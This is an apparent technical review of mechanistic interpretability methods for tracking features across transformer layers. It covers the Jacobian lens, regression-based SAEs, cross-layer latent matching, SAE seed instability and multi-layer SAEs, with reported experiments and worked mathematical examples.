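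Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the prompt about legs changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". On 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, such a swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly, as it would if the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8".

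The most relevant test of the shared-channel idea applied the same swap to different questions. If several later computations read "France" in the same form, swapping it for "China" should change the answer to each question about France, whether about its capital, language or continent. The test covered sixteen questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling its strength raised this to 101 (53%). Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap. Countries worked best. Number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers by other means or because the vectors for single number tokens don't match its working representation.

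These swaps show that different computations can use a concept in the form the lens describes, but not that they all use the same vector, written once. The researchers repeated the swap across a band of layers, and each layer has its own J-lens vectors, so the later layers didn't have to rely on what an earlier layer had passed on.

Only a small part of a concept's representation lies along J-lens vectors, but that part has much of the influence on the model's answer. For 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the team used average activations, not the lens, to derive a direction for the intermediate concept. They then split this direction into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials,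 and in only 6% when the team also held the J-lens part fixed in the later layers so that the model couldn't rebuild it from the remainder.

In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the model was likely to output, since removing those would delete the answer. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text. Gurnee and colleagues compare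 this division of labour with theories of conscious access in humans.

The lens can read a concept even when the model doesn't use it for the task. When the model received a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to identify the passage's language, and when it was to name a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish after the swap. The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. In another test, it broke lines at the right width although no number appeared in the readings. Numbers appeared only when the prompt included a question about the length of a line.

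Gurnee and colleagues also checked the weights for signs that many components read J-lens vectors. They passed single vectors through the next layer's MLP and compared the lengths of the outputs with those produced by random directions. In the middle of the network, J-lens vectors produced outputs about ten times as long as random directions did, while the vectors that individual neurons write produced outputs about as long as random directions did. J-lens vectors also connected to more neurons. However, the lens derives its vectors from their effects on the model's output, so one would expect later blocks to respond to them more strongly than to arbitrary directions.

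### Limits of a single average

The lens has one vector per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no vector of its own. Barez and colleagues point out that the logit and tuned lenses share this limit. Extensions for longer words and phrases exist, but the main experiments use single tokens, and most of them use Claude models. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results on a much smaller model.

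Another limitation is that an average of many Jacobians may not resemble any of them, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They computed 768 Jacobians in each of four open models. In each model, the singular values of the average, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, looked unlike those of the individual Jacobians.

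They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between positions, $G$ its average over distances within a context, and $J$ the average of $G$ over contexts. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\|Jv\| = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|Kv\|}_{\text{magnitude}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|Gv\|}{\mathbb{E}\|Kv\|}}_{\text{coherence across positions}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\|Jv\|}{\mathbb{E}\|Gv\|}}_{\text{coherence across contexts}}$$

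The two ratios lie between 0 and 1. If a direction has the effect $(1, 0)$ in one context and $(0, 1)$ in another, the average effect is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has length 0.71, so its coherence across contexts is 0.71. If the two effects are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the coherence is 0, and the direction does not show up in the lens even though it has a strong effect in both contexts. The lens therefore gives more weight to features whose effect is large and stays the same across positions and contexts, such as the topic of a document, and less weight to features whose effect changes from word to word, such as parts of speech.

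Ostrow and colleagues tested this on two-layer transformers that they trained on artificial sequences with known hidden variables. They changed how long a variable kept its value, how fast it rotated or how often a second variable reversed its meaning, and predicted how the lens would rank the variables. The predictions were almost always right, but these are toy models in which the researchers could set each property directly.

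They also proved that a direction can dominate the lens and still explain arbitrarily little of the activations' variance. Their counterexample has two perpendicular directions. The first always has the same effect. The second has an equally strong effect, but its sign alternates from position to position and flips at random between contexts, so its average is zero and the lens retains only the first. The activations' variance along each direction can be chosen independently of these effects. If the variance is 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second, the first explains only $0.01/1.01$, or about 1%, of the total. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing the lens.

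In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random vectors explained. This low share means that the lens leaves out most of what the stream contains, but by the proof, it is not evidence about how much the vectors matter to the model.

Two proposals keep the single matrix but change how the average treats different positions. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Some pair a position with itself or a neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or respond to, many others. When they built the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the number of places where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered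 it to 16.5. The gain varied by task, with none on multi-step factual questions, and the team describes the work as unfinished.

The J++ lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, is a more elaborate version. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight averages with weights that may be negative:

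$$J_l^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{l,i}\, J_{l,i}$$

It also changes how derivatives pass back through normalisation and the MLPs, to keep noise from building up. To choose the weights, Ayonrinde and Lindsey used tasks with known intermediate steps, such as a question about the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and favoured clusters that helped the lens read "heart". They report better readings than with the original lens. However, the matrix no longer describes an average effect. The matrix also depends partly on labelled examples of what the lens should find, so it needs testing on other kinds of intermediate steps.

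### Predicting one layer from another

One can also relate two layers by regression, which finds the linear map that best predicts one from the other. For an earlier activation $h$ and a later one $y$, the matrix with the smallest average squared error is

$$W^{*} = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Like the tuned lens, regression relies on correlations. Yan and colleagues show that it gives the same matrix as the average Jacobian if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, a later layer might compute $h^3$ from a single number $h$. If $h$ has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative is $3\,\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 3$ and the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4] = 3$. But if $h$ is always either 1 or $-1$, then $h^3 = h$ and the regression slope is 1, although the derivative is 3 at both points. Ostrow and colleagues object that the activations of transformers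 are far from Gaussian, in part because of their outlier dimensions. The two kinds of map can therefore differ in practice, and accurate predictions from regression don't establish how a change to the earlier layer would affect the later one.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, use regression to keep SAEs at different layers from learning the same thing. They choose a few layers and fit an affine map from each to the next one chosen:

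$$h^{(m+1)} \approx A_m h^{(m)} + c_m, \qquad r^{(m+1)} = h^{(m+1)} - \big(A_m h^{(m)} + c_m\big)$$

In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the maps explain a large share of the later layer's variance, and in Gemma the average share falls as the layers get farther apart. The team then trains a standard SAE on the first layer and, for each later layer, an SAE on only the remainder $r$. For example, if the map predicts $(1, 2)$ and the later activation is $(1, 2.5)$, the SAE receives $(0, 0.5)$, scaled to a standard size. To rebuild a later layer, the method passes the rebuilt earlier layer through the map and adds the SAE's output.

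In this view, a latent with direction $v$ at the first layer persists as $A_1 v$ at the second and $A_2 A_1 v$ at the third, without separate latents at those layers. Its direction may change, as long as one linear map accounts for the change. However, anything a later block newly computes also counts as carried forward if it can be predicted linearly from the earlier layer. A map can also explain a high share of the variance mostly by capturing a few large components, while missing many small features.

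Poduval and colleagues compared the method with ordinary SAEs, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents per layer. In Pythia, the new dictionaries contained fewer latents with similar directions, but they reconstructed only 78 to 86% of the variance in the activations, depending on the number of active latents $k$, compared with 82 to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But they preserved more of the model's ability to predict text than ordinary SAEs did when the team replaced all four chosen layers at once and gave each SAE the activations of the undisturbed model. With $k = 320$, the model's loss was 2.398, close to the original 2.260.

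In practice, a replacement at one layer changes what the SAEs at later layers receive. With this effect included, ordinary SAEs did better in Pythia when $k$ was very small, and the new ones did better at $k = 160$ and 320. In Gemma, which the team tested only at $k = 160$, the new SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on the spacing of the layers, about half the rise of 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. Even a rise of 0.74 is severe, because it cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to less than half its original value.

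Some of the advantage may come from how the method rebuilds later layers. An ordinary SAE rebuilds its layer from its own $k$ active latents, whereas the new method also uses the latents active at all the earlier chosen layers. Both use the same total number of active latents, but the new method rebuilds each later layer from more of them.

The team also asked whether the effects of several replacements simply add up. If $\Delta_S$ is the rise in loss from replacing a set of layers $S$ together, and $\Delta_{\{l\}}$ the rise from replacing layer $l$ alone, the interaction is

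$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{l \in S}\Delta_{\{l\}}$$

If two replacements each raise the loss by 0.5 on their own and by 0.7 together, the interaction is $0.7 - (0.5 + 0.5) = -0.3$. For ordinary SAEs in Pythia, the interaction was strongly negative, especially at small $k$. One possible reason is that two SAEs lose the same information, which adds to the joint loss only once. With the new SAEs, the interaction was much closer to zero from $k = 80$ upwards, so tests on single layers predicted the joint effect better.

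The results for individual latents depended on the task. In Gemma, the single best new latent identified properties of a text, such as its topic or language, with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better at removing a misleading attribute from the activations while keeping the information needed for the task, and the gap was largest when the team removed latents at all four layers at once. Removing the new latents together may also delete information that the model needs.

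## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

A linear map relates two layers as wholes, but it doesn't show which latent at layer 13, if any, continues latent 300 at layer 12. Public collections already contain SAEs for every layer of several models, so the approach that takes the least compute is to pair up the latents of these trained SAEs.

### SAE Match

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) proposed SAE Match, which compares only the weights of the SAEs and needs no text. The method assumes that neighbouring layers have largely the same latents in a different order, and searches for the reordering, or permutation, that lines them up.

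The first step puts the two dictionaries on a common scale. The Gemma 2 SAEs use JumpReLU, so a latent is active only if its encoder value exceeds its learned threshold $\theta_i$. The stream grows longer with depth, and the average threshold grows with it, while the decoder directions keep similar lengths. SAE Match therefore moves each threshold into the weights, which the researchers call folding:

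$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad v_i' = \theta_i v_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder, $b_i$ its bias and $v_i$ its decoder direction. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the encoder value is 6, so the latent adds $6v$ to the reconstruction. After folding, the value is 1.5, which exceeds the new threshold of 1, and the latent still adds $1.5 \times 4v = 6v$. Folding doesn't change the SAE's output, but the length of the folded direction is now the smallest amount the latent adds when active.

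The second step looks for the permutation $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance between paired latents at layers $A$ and $B$:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\|v_i'^{A} - v_{\pi(i)}'^{B}\big\|^2 = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i v_i'^{A} \cdot v_{\pi(i)}'^{B}$$

The two forms are equivalent because permuting the vectors doesn't change the sum of their lengths. The main experiments also include the encoder weights. In a test on layers 19 and 20, decoder directions alone worked about as well, while encoder weights alone worked poorly. With 16,384 latents per layer, there are too many permutations to try them all, but this is a linear assignment problem, which long-established algorithms solve efficiently.

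The best one-to-one pairing can differ from pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour. Suppose the earlier layer has the folded directions $A_1 = (4, 3)$, $A_2 = (0, 5)$ and $A_3 = (-5, 0)$, and the later layer has $B_1 = (3, 4)$, $B_2 = (5, 0)$ and $B_3 = (-4, 3)$. Their squared distances are:

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| $A_2$ | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| $A_3$ | 80 | 100 | 10 |

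$B_1$ is the nearest neighbour of both $A_1$ and $A_2$, $B_3$ is the nearest neighbour of $A_3$, and $B_2$ is the nearest neighbour of none of them. Any one-to-one pairing that matches $A_1$ with $B_1$ has a total distance of at least $2 + 50 + 10 = 62$. The best pairing matches $A_1$ with $B_2$, $A_2$ with $B_1$ and $A_3$ with $B_3$, for a total of 30. $A_1$ is therefore matched with $B_2$, at a cosine of 0.8, instead of $B_1$, at a cosine of 0.96.

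That is not always an improvement. If a block merged $A_1$ and $A_2$ into $B_1$ and created $B_2$ from scratch, the nearest-neighbour matches were correct. A one-to-one pairing can't represent merging or splitting, and it gives every latent a partner even if the other layer has nothing similar. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match in this way.

For layers further apart, one can solve the assignment directly or chain the pairings of neighbouring layers. If latent 300 at layer 12 is paired with latent 41 at layer 13, and latent 41 is paired with latent 7 at layer 14, then chaining matches 300 to 7. Because similarity doesn't carry over reliably from one pairing to the next, the researchers expected chained matches to get worse as the layers got further apart.

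### Results on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method mainly on the 26-layer Gemma 2 model. GPT-4o mini judged whether paired latents had the same meaning by comparing public descriptions written by GPT-4o. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, from 100 chains of latents across 16 layers. In the early layers almost no pairs had the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Pairings that started at layers 10, 12 and 20 gradually became less similar in meaning but stayed clearly related for about five layers. Chained pairings worked for nearby layers but did worse than direct pairings over longer distances.

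Folding made the paired weights more similar on the folded scale, but this was bound to happen because the folded method minimises that distance. GPT-4o mini also rated the folded pairs as more alike, which is better evidence for folding. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared variants of the method on layers 14 and 15. Folding had almost no effect on the quality of the pairing unless the encoder biases were also included. It was useful for carrying activations from one layer to the next, since it corrects for their different scales. In the same comparison, nearest neighbours by cosine similarity predicted the later layer better than any one-to-one pairing did.

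To test the pairing on the running model, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer. They encoded the stream before it, reordered the active latents according to the pairing, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's loss only slightly. As a control, they skipped the layer without matching, by passing on the earlier SAE's own reconstruction. The matched version explained less of the next layer's variance than this control in the early layers, and about as much in later layers. The small increase in loss therefore mostly shows that the model can do without one later layer, as the layer-deletion experiments had already found. It still rules out a badly wrong pairing, which would have decoded the active latents into unrelated directions.

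Sparsity also affects the result. For layers 20 and 21, the team compared five pairs of SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of active latents. The matched reconstruction explained the most variance at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the stream poorly even before matching. Above an L0 of 100, there were more latents to match, and the wrong matches made the reconstruction less accurate.

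The researchers think that uneven sparsity is the main reason for the poor results in early layers. The SAEs at layers 3 and 4 average 59 and 125 active latents per token, so at least 66 latents at layer 4 have no active partner on a typical token. Choosing SAEs with similar L0 improved the explained variance considerably. But uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because L0 is already fairly even between layers 5 and 10, at 68 to 77, and the descriptions still rarely agree there. Early latents may also respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions less reliable. Paired latents in the early layers sometimes activated together even though their descriptions differed.

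### Matching by activity

Balcells and colleagues compared latents by when they are active, which avoided the problem of scale. At their strict threshold, a correlation of 0.95, fewer than half of GPT-2 small's latents count as passed on to the next layer, and about a fifth do in the later layers.

This approach needs far more computation. With 24,576 latents per layer, there are more than six billion pairs of latents across the model's eleven pairs of adjacent layers. Most latents are also rarely active. Even with 10 million tokens of text, 86% of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer, too seldom to estimate a correlation well. Repeating the calculation with 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.0002 on average, but so many of them are near zero that the average is weak evidence about how much the strong correlations changed.

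Comparing when latents are active can reveal relationships that a one-to-one pairing misses. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 is almost never active without two latents at layer 1, one for Baltic countries and one for names of places, especially in Estonia. Each has a necessity of at least 0.999, so both are active in at least 99.8% of the cases where the Estonia latent is. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. A true AND would also require the Estonia latent to be active whenever both earlier ones are, which necessity doesn't measure. They also found a relationship resembling OR, in which a layer-1 latent for the word "Life" is active whenever either of two narrower latents is. One is for organisations with "Life" in their name, and the other is for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

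The team also ran standard clustering algorithms on the whole graph of similarities. Many clusters were simple chains with one latent per layer. Some grouped latents for a single subject, such as the programming language C++, but one combined latents for the names "Allen" and "Adams".

The two methods give different results for depth. In Gemma 2, pairs match better in later layers, whereas in GPT-2 small fewer latents are passed on there. The studies used different models and SAEs, and their criteria differ greatly in strictness. If later layers mostly split features into narrower versions, the correlations would fall below 0.95 while the descriptions would remain similar. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require applying both methods to the same dictionaries.

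### Feature flow graphs

A match between two layers' residual streams doesn't reveal whether the block in between changed the feature. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* adds dictionaries for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. For a latent with direction $f$ in the stream after a layer, the method finds the most similar direction in each of three dictionaries $P$, trained on the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output:

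$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot v_k^{(P)}$$

All directions have length 1, so the scores are cosines. If only the earlier stream has a high score, the feature was probably there already and passed through unchanged. High scores for both the earlier stream and a block suggest that the block modified the feature, while a high score for only a block suggests that the block created it. If all three scores are low, the method does not explain where the feature came from. Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a graph of a feature's possible ancestors. Unlike SAE Match, the graph can represent splits, since several latents may share an ancestor.

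The study checked the scores against activity in Gemma 2 on web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. For every active latent, it recorded which of the three best matches were active on the same token. The most common result was that none were active. In roughly the last ten layers, a growing share of latents had an active match only in the earlier stream, and after layer 18 fewer had an active match only in the MLP output. This suggests that later layers create fewer new features. Matches in the attention output were rare in Gemma but common in Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers suspect that the attention SAEs they had trained for Gemma weren't very good.

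Interventions gave some support for a causal link between matched latents. The researchers subtracted a matched latent's contribution from the model's activations at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. In most cases, though, they had to remove all the active matches to switch the later latent off, and often it stayed active even then, so the graph doesn't include all of the latent's causes.

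One graph starts at a latent for particle physics at layer 24. Going backwards, the descriptions of the matched latents stay close to that subject through layer 8. At layer 7, the best match in the MLP output has a cosine of 0.82 and concerns datasets and measurement, while the best match in the earlier stream has a cosine of only 0.30 and concerns dark matter. The study interprets this as the MLP adding the idea of measurement to an existing feature, but a cosine of 0.30 makes it doubtful that the earlier latent is an ancestor at all. The chain ends at layer 0 with a latent that GPT-4o described as neglect or care in family relationships, so following the best available match at each step can lead far from the original subject.

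Other researchers had found that strongly activating a latent for London at layer 12 made the model write about fashion shows and exhibitions. In the flow graph, the latent's ancestors are about fashion, and the study suggests that the London latent inherited this meaning from them. Its researchers looked at the graph after they knew what steering would do, so this example also does not test whether the graph can predict the effects of steering.

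### Steering at several layers

The flow graphs also provide sets of related latents for steering. In the main test, the researchers tried to stop Gemma 2 from writing about scientific concepts after a prompt on the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They started with ten latents, traced their graphs, and kept the relatives whose descriptions fitted the theme. GPT-4o mini then scored the text for the presence of the theme and for coherence, and the researchers combined the two scores:

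$$(1 - \text{theme}) \times \text{coherence}$$

With both scores scaled from 0 to 1, a text with a theme score of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.9 gets $(1 - 0.2) \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Suppressing latents from the graphs worked better than suppressing only the original ten, and it depended less on choosing the right strength. Spreading the intervention over all layers up to a given one also worked better than intervening at that layer alone, possibly because many small changes distort the stream less than one large change.

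Results were more mixed for promoting a theme. The researchers tried anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and found that steering at several layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller experiment on research methods, the best results came from layer 5, which contained none of the initial latents, though the researchers hadn't tuned the settings properly.

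The matching's contribution is hard to determine because the graphs added more latents to intervene on, and people had selected these by their descriptions. A fair comparison would use the same number of latents, chosen by description without the graphs. The suppression test also covered only one theme and one prompt.

### Dictionaries that differ by chance

Two SAEs can learn different latents even when trained on the same activations from the same layer, so a missing match may not reflect a change in the model, though all these methods count it as one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level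 of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

Their figure doesn't hold for every SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Matching by nearest neighbour and by one-to-one assignment gave similar results here.

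Even if a layer did nothing and the streams before and after it were identical, two SAEs like Gerasimov's would leave about a quarter of the latents without a match. A reader could mistake these for features that the layer had removed. This quarter can't be subtracted from the share that vanishes in Balcells's study, because that study used other SAEs and a stricter criterion. The proper control is to train two SAEs at the same layer, match them by the same rule, and compare the result with the match between layers. Neither Balagansky's nor Balcells's team did this.

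Balcells and colleagues searched the next SAE's reconstruction error to check whether that SAE had missed the vanished features altogether. This search doesn't rule out that the SAE represented the same content with a different set of latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens. The unstable latents had different directions in every run, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time. For example, one SAE might use the directions

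$$(1, 0, 0), \quad (0, 1, 0), \quad (0, 0, 1)$$

and another might use

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular directions and span the whole three-dimensional space. The largest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. If this happened at neighbouring layers, matching features individually would show three features vanishing and three new ones appearing, while comparing the subspaces would show no change.

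The most important latents tend to be more stable. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. A missing match is therefore more informative for a frequent latent with a broad meaning than for one that responds to a fragment of a word.

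One could also match only latents known to be stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. They did this at a single layer, so we don't yet know whether such dictionaries would match better between layers.

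### Training each dictionary to predict the next

Another response is to build the connections between layers into the training. Crosscoders do this by training one dictionary for several layers jointly. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train it to predict which latents will be active at the next one. The dictionary at layer $t$ encodes the stream $h^{(t)}$ and decodes it into a prediction of the following layer's stream:

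$$z^{(t)} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)} h^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}\big), \qquad \hat{h}^{(t+1)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)} z^{(t)} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t)}$$

In the first phase of training, 64 latents are active per token and each dictionary learns to predict the next stream itself. The second phase allows only 32 and works backwards from the output. The last dictionary learns to preserve the model's predictions. Each earlier one then passes its predicted stream through the encoder of the dictionary above it, which stays fixed, and minimises the error in the resulting latents:

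$$\hat{z}^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)} \hat{h}^{(t+1)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t+1)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big\|\hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $z^{(t+1)}$ contains the latents that the next dictionary finds in the real stream.

Kaneko and colleagues compared the method with seven others on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. To measure how clearly a latent matches a successor, they took the dot product of its decoder direction with each row of the next layer's encoder and calculated the five largest products' share of the total, ignoring signs. This share averaged 54% with the new method, 20 to 24% with ordinary SAEs, depending on the model, and 33 to 39% with crosscoders. The encoder values at one layer also predicted those at the next with an $R^2$ of 0.59, compared with 0.32 for assuming that the stream stays the same.

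The linked latents also have more similar meanings. The team took 50 latents from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and had one language model describe each latent and its strongest successor. A second model compared the descriptions and judged 72% of the pairs to be about the same concept, compared with 48% for an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs. In one chain, a latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" at layer 14 had clear successors up to layer 17. In another, a latent for speech split into one for the content and one for attributing it to a speaker.

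To compare steering, the researchers adjusted each method's strength so that all methods changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. The new method had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every other method in 12. The gains in sentiment were modest. In Gemma 2 2B, the new method changed the probability that a classifier rated the text as positive by an average of 0.213, compared with 0.193 for the next best method and 0.161 for ordinary SAEs.

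Two neighbouring dictionaries no longer differ merely because they started from different random weights, but a match may now reflect the training instead of the model, because the training rewards latents for having a predictable successor. One of the team's controls shows how strong this influence is. They trained two sets of dictionaries for the same model, GPT-2 Large, with the same starting point, data and schedule. One set had the next latents as its target, and the other had the next stream. The share of the five strongest connections was 55% for the first set and 31% for the second.

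Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective, and rely mainly on the steering and ablation results as independent evidence. Those results show that the latents can be used to influence the output, but this is compatible with several ways of dividing the stream into features. A latent's predictable successor in the next layer may also be a different feature, because a dictionary that predicts the next layer also learns what the layer computes. The researchers averaged their results over five random starts but didn't test whether the same latents, or chains of latents, appeared each time.

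## One dictionary for all layers

Latents from separate dictionaries can fail to match because each dictionary divides up the same content differently. Training one dictionary on the activations of every layer avoids this problem. Latent 300, for example, is then the same latent with the same direction at every layer, and checking where it is active shows how far it persists. However, the method assumes that a feature keeps its direction across layers. If the direction changes with depth, the latent stops responding even though the feature is still there.

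### A shared dictionary for BERT

The approach goes back to Yun and colleagues. Because each layer's vector is a running sum, they expected the same components to appear at every depth. They pooled the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT and modelled each vector $x$ as

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the latents' directions, $\alpha$ contains their strengths, most of which are zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error. An optimisation algorithm, rather than an encoder, searches for the best $\alpha$ for each vector, without using the vector's layer number.

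To locate a latent in the network, the team averaged the latent's 1,000 largest strengths at each layer. Latents for the meanings of single words peaked early, while most latents that peaked after layer 6 responded to longer patterns. One latent, for strings of adjectives, began to form at layer 4 and was reliable by layer 8. Another responded at layers 4 and 6 to numbers and brackets in general, including football results and cast lists. At layer 8 it responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres.

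At layer 4, the latent for "left" as a verb identified this use about as well as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. But the team fitted the latent's classifier to this one word, whereas the fine-tuned model labels all words.

Yun's claim that strong early features last to the final layer is based on these averages of 1,000 strengths. The team picked the strengths separately at each layer, so they could come from different words at different layers. A latent could therefore have a smooth curve without staying active on any single word.

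### The multi-layer SAE

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Tim Lawson and three colleagues at the University of Bristol followed individual tokens by training one TopK SAE on the residual stream from every layer. They treated each layer's activation as a separate training example, so ten tokens passing through twelve layers give 120 examples. They first tried joining the layers into one long input, but dropped this because it produces a single set of latent strengths for all layers rather than one for each layer.

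Activations in the residual stream get larger with depth, so an ordinary squared error would give the late layers the most weight. The team instead minimised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared error by the activations' variance.

Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, and the SAE fails to reconstruct a tenth of the variance at each. The squared errors are 0.1 and 10, so the late layer would count a hundred times as much in a loss that summed them, while the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.1 at both layers.

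In most experiments, the SAE had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and 32 of them were active for each token at each layer. One SAE for all six layers of Pythia-70M therefore has 32,768 latents, compared with 196,608 for six separate SAEs of the same width. Training it takes about as much compute as training the separate SAEs on the same amount of text.

The table shows the average FVU and how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the stream at one layer.

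| Model | FVU | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

The results are similar across the Pythia models but much worse for Gemma. Gemma's loss rises by 1.483, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by more than three quarters, even though the team trained its SAE on 2.5 billion tokens instead of the usual 1 billion. Llama has the highest FVU but the smallest rise in loss, so the variance its SAE misses seems to matter little for predicting text.

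In the three smallest Pythia models, the shared SAE did about as well at each layer as an SAE trained only on that layer. Each single-layer SAE did best on the layer it was trained on. In Pythia-410M, the error changed sharply between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5, which suggests that the representation changes abruptly between those layers.

A shared dictionary could still contain a separate version of each latent for every layer. To check, the team compared the directions of all pairs of latents. Pairs with high cosine similarity were only slightly more common than among random vectors. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was between 0.18 and 0.28, depending on the model, so near-copies must be rare.

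### Which layers a latent is active at

The team expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the network. One reason was that activations at neighbouring layers were similar. Their average cosine similarity rose with model size from Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B. Depth may explain some of this rise, since larger models often have more layers and each layer may then change the stream less.

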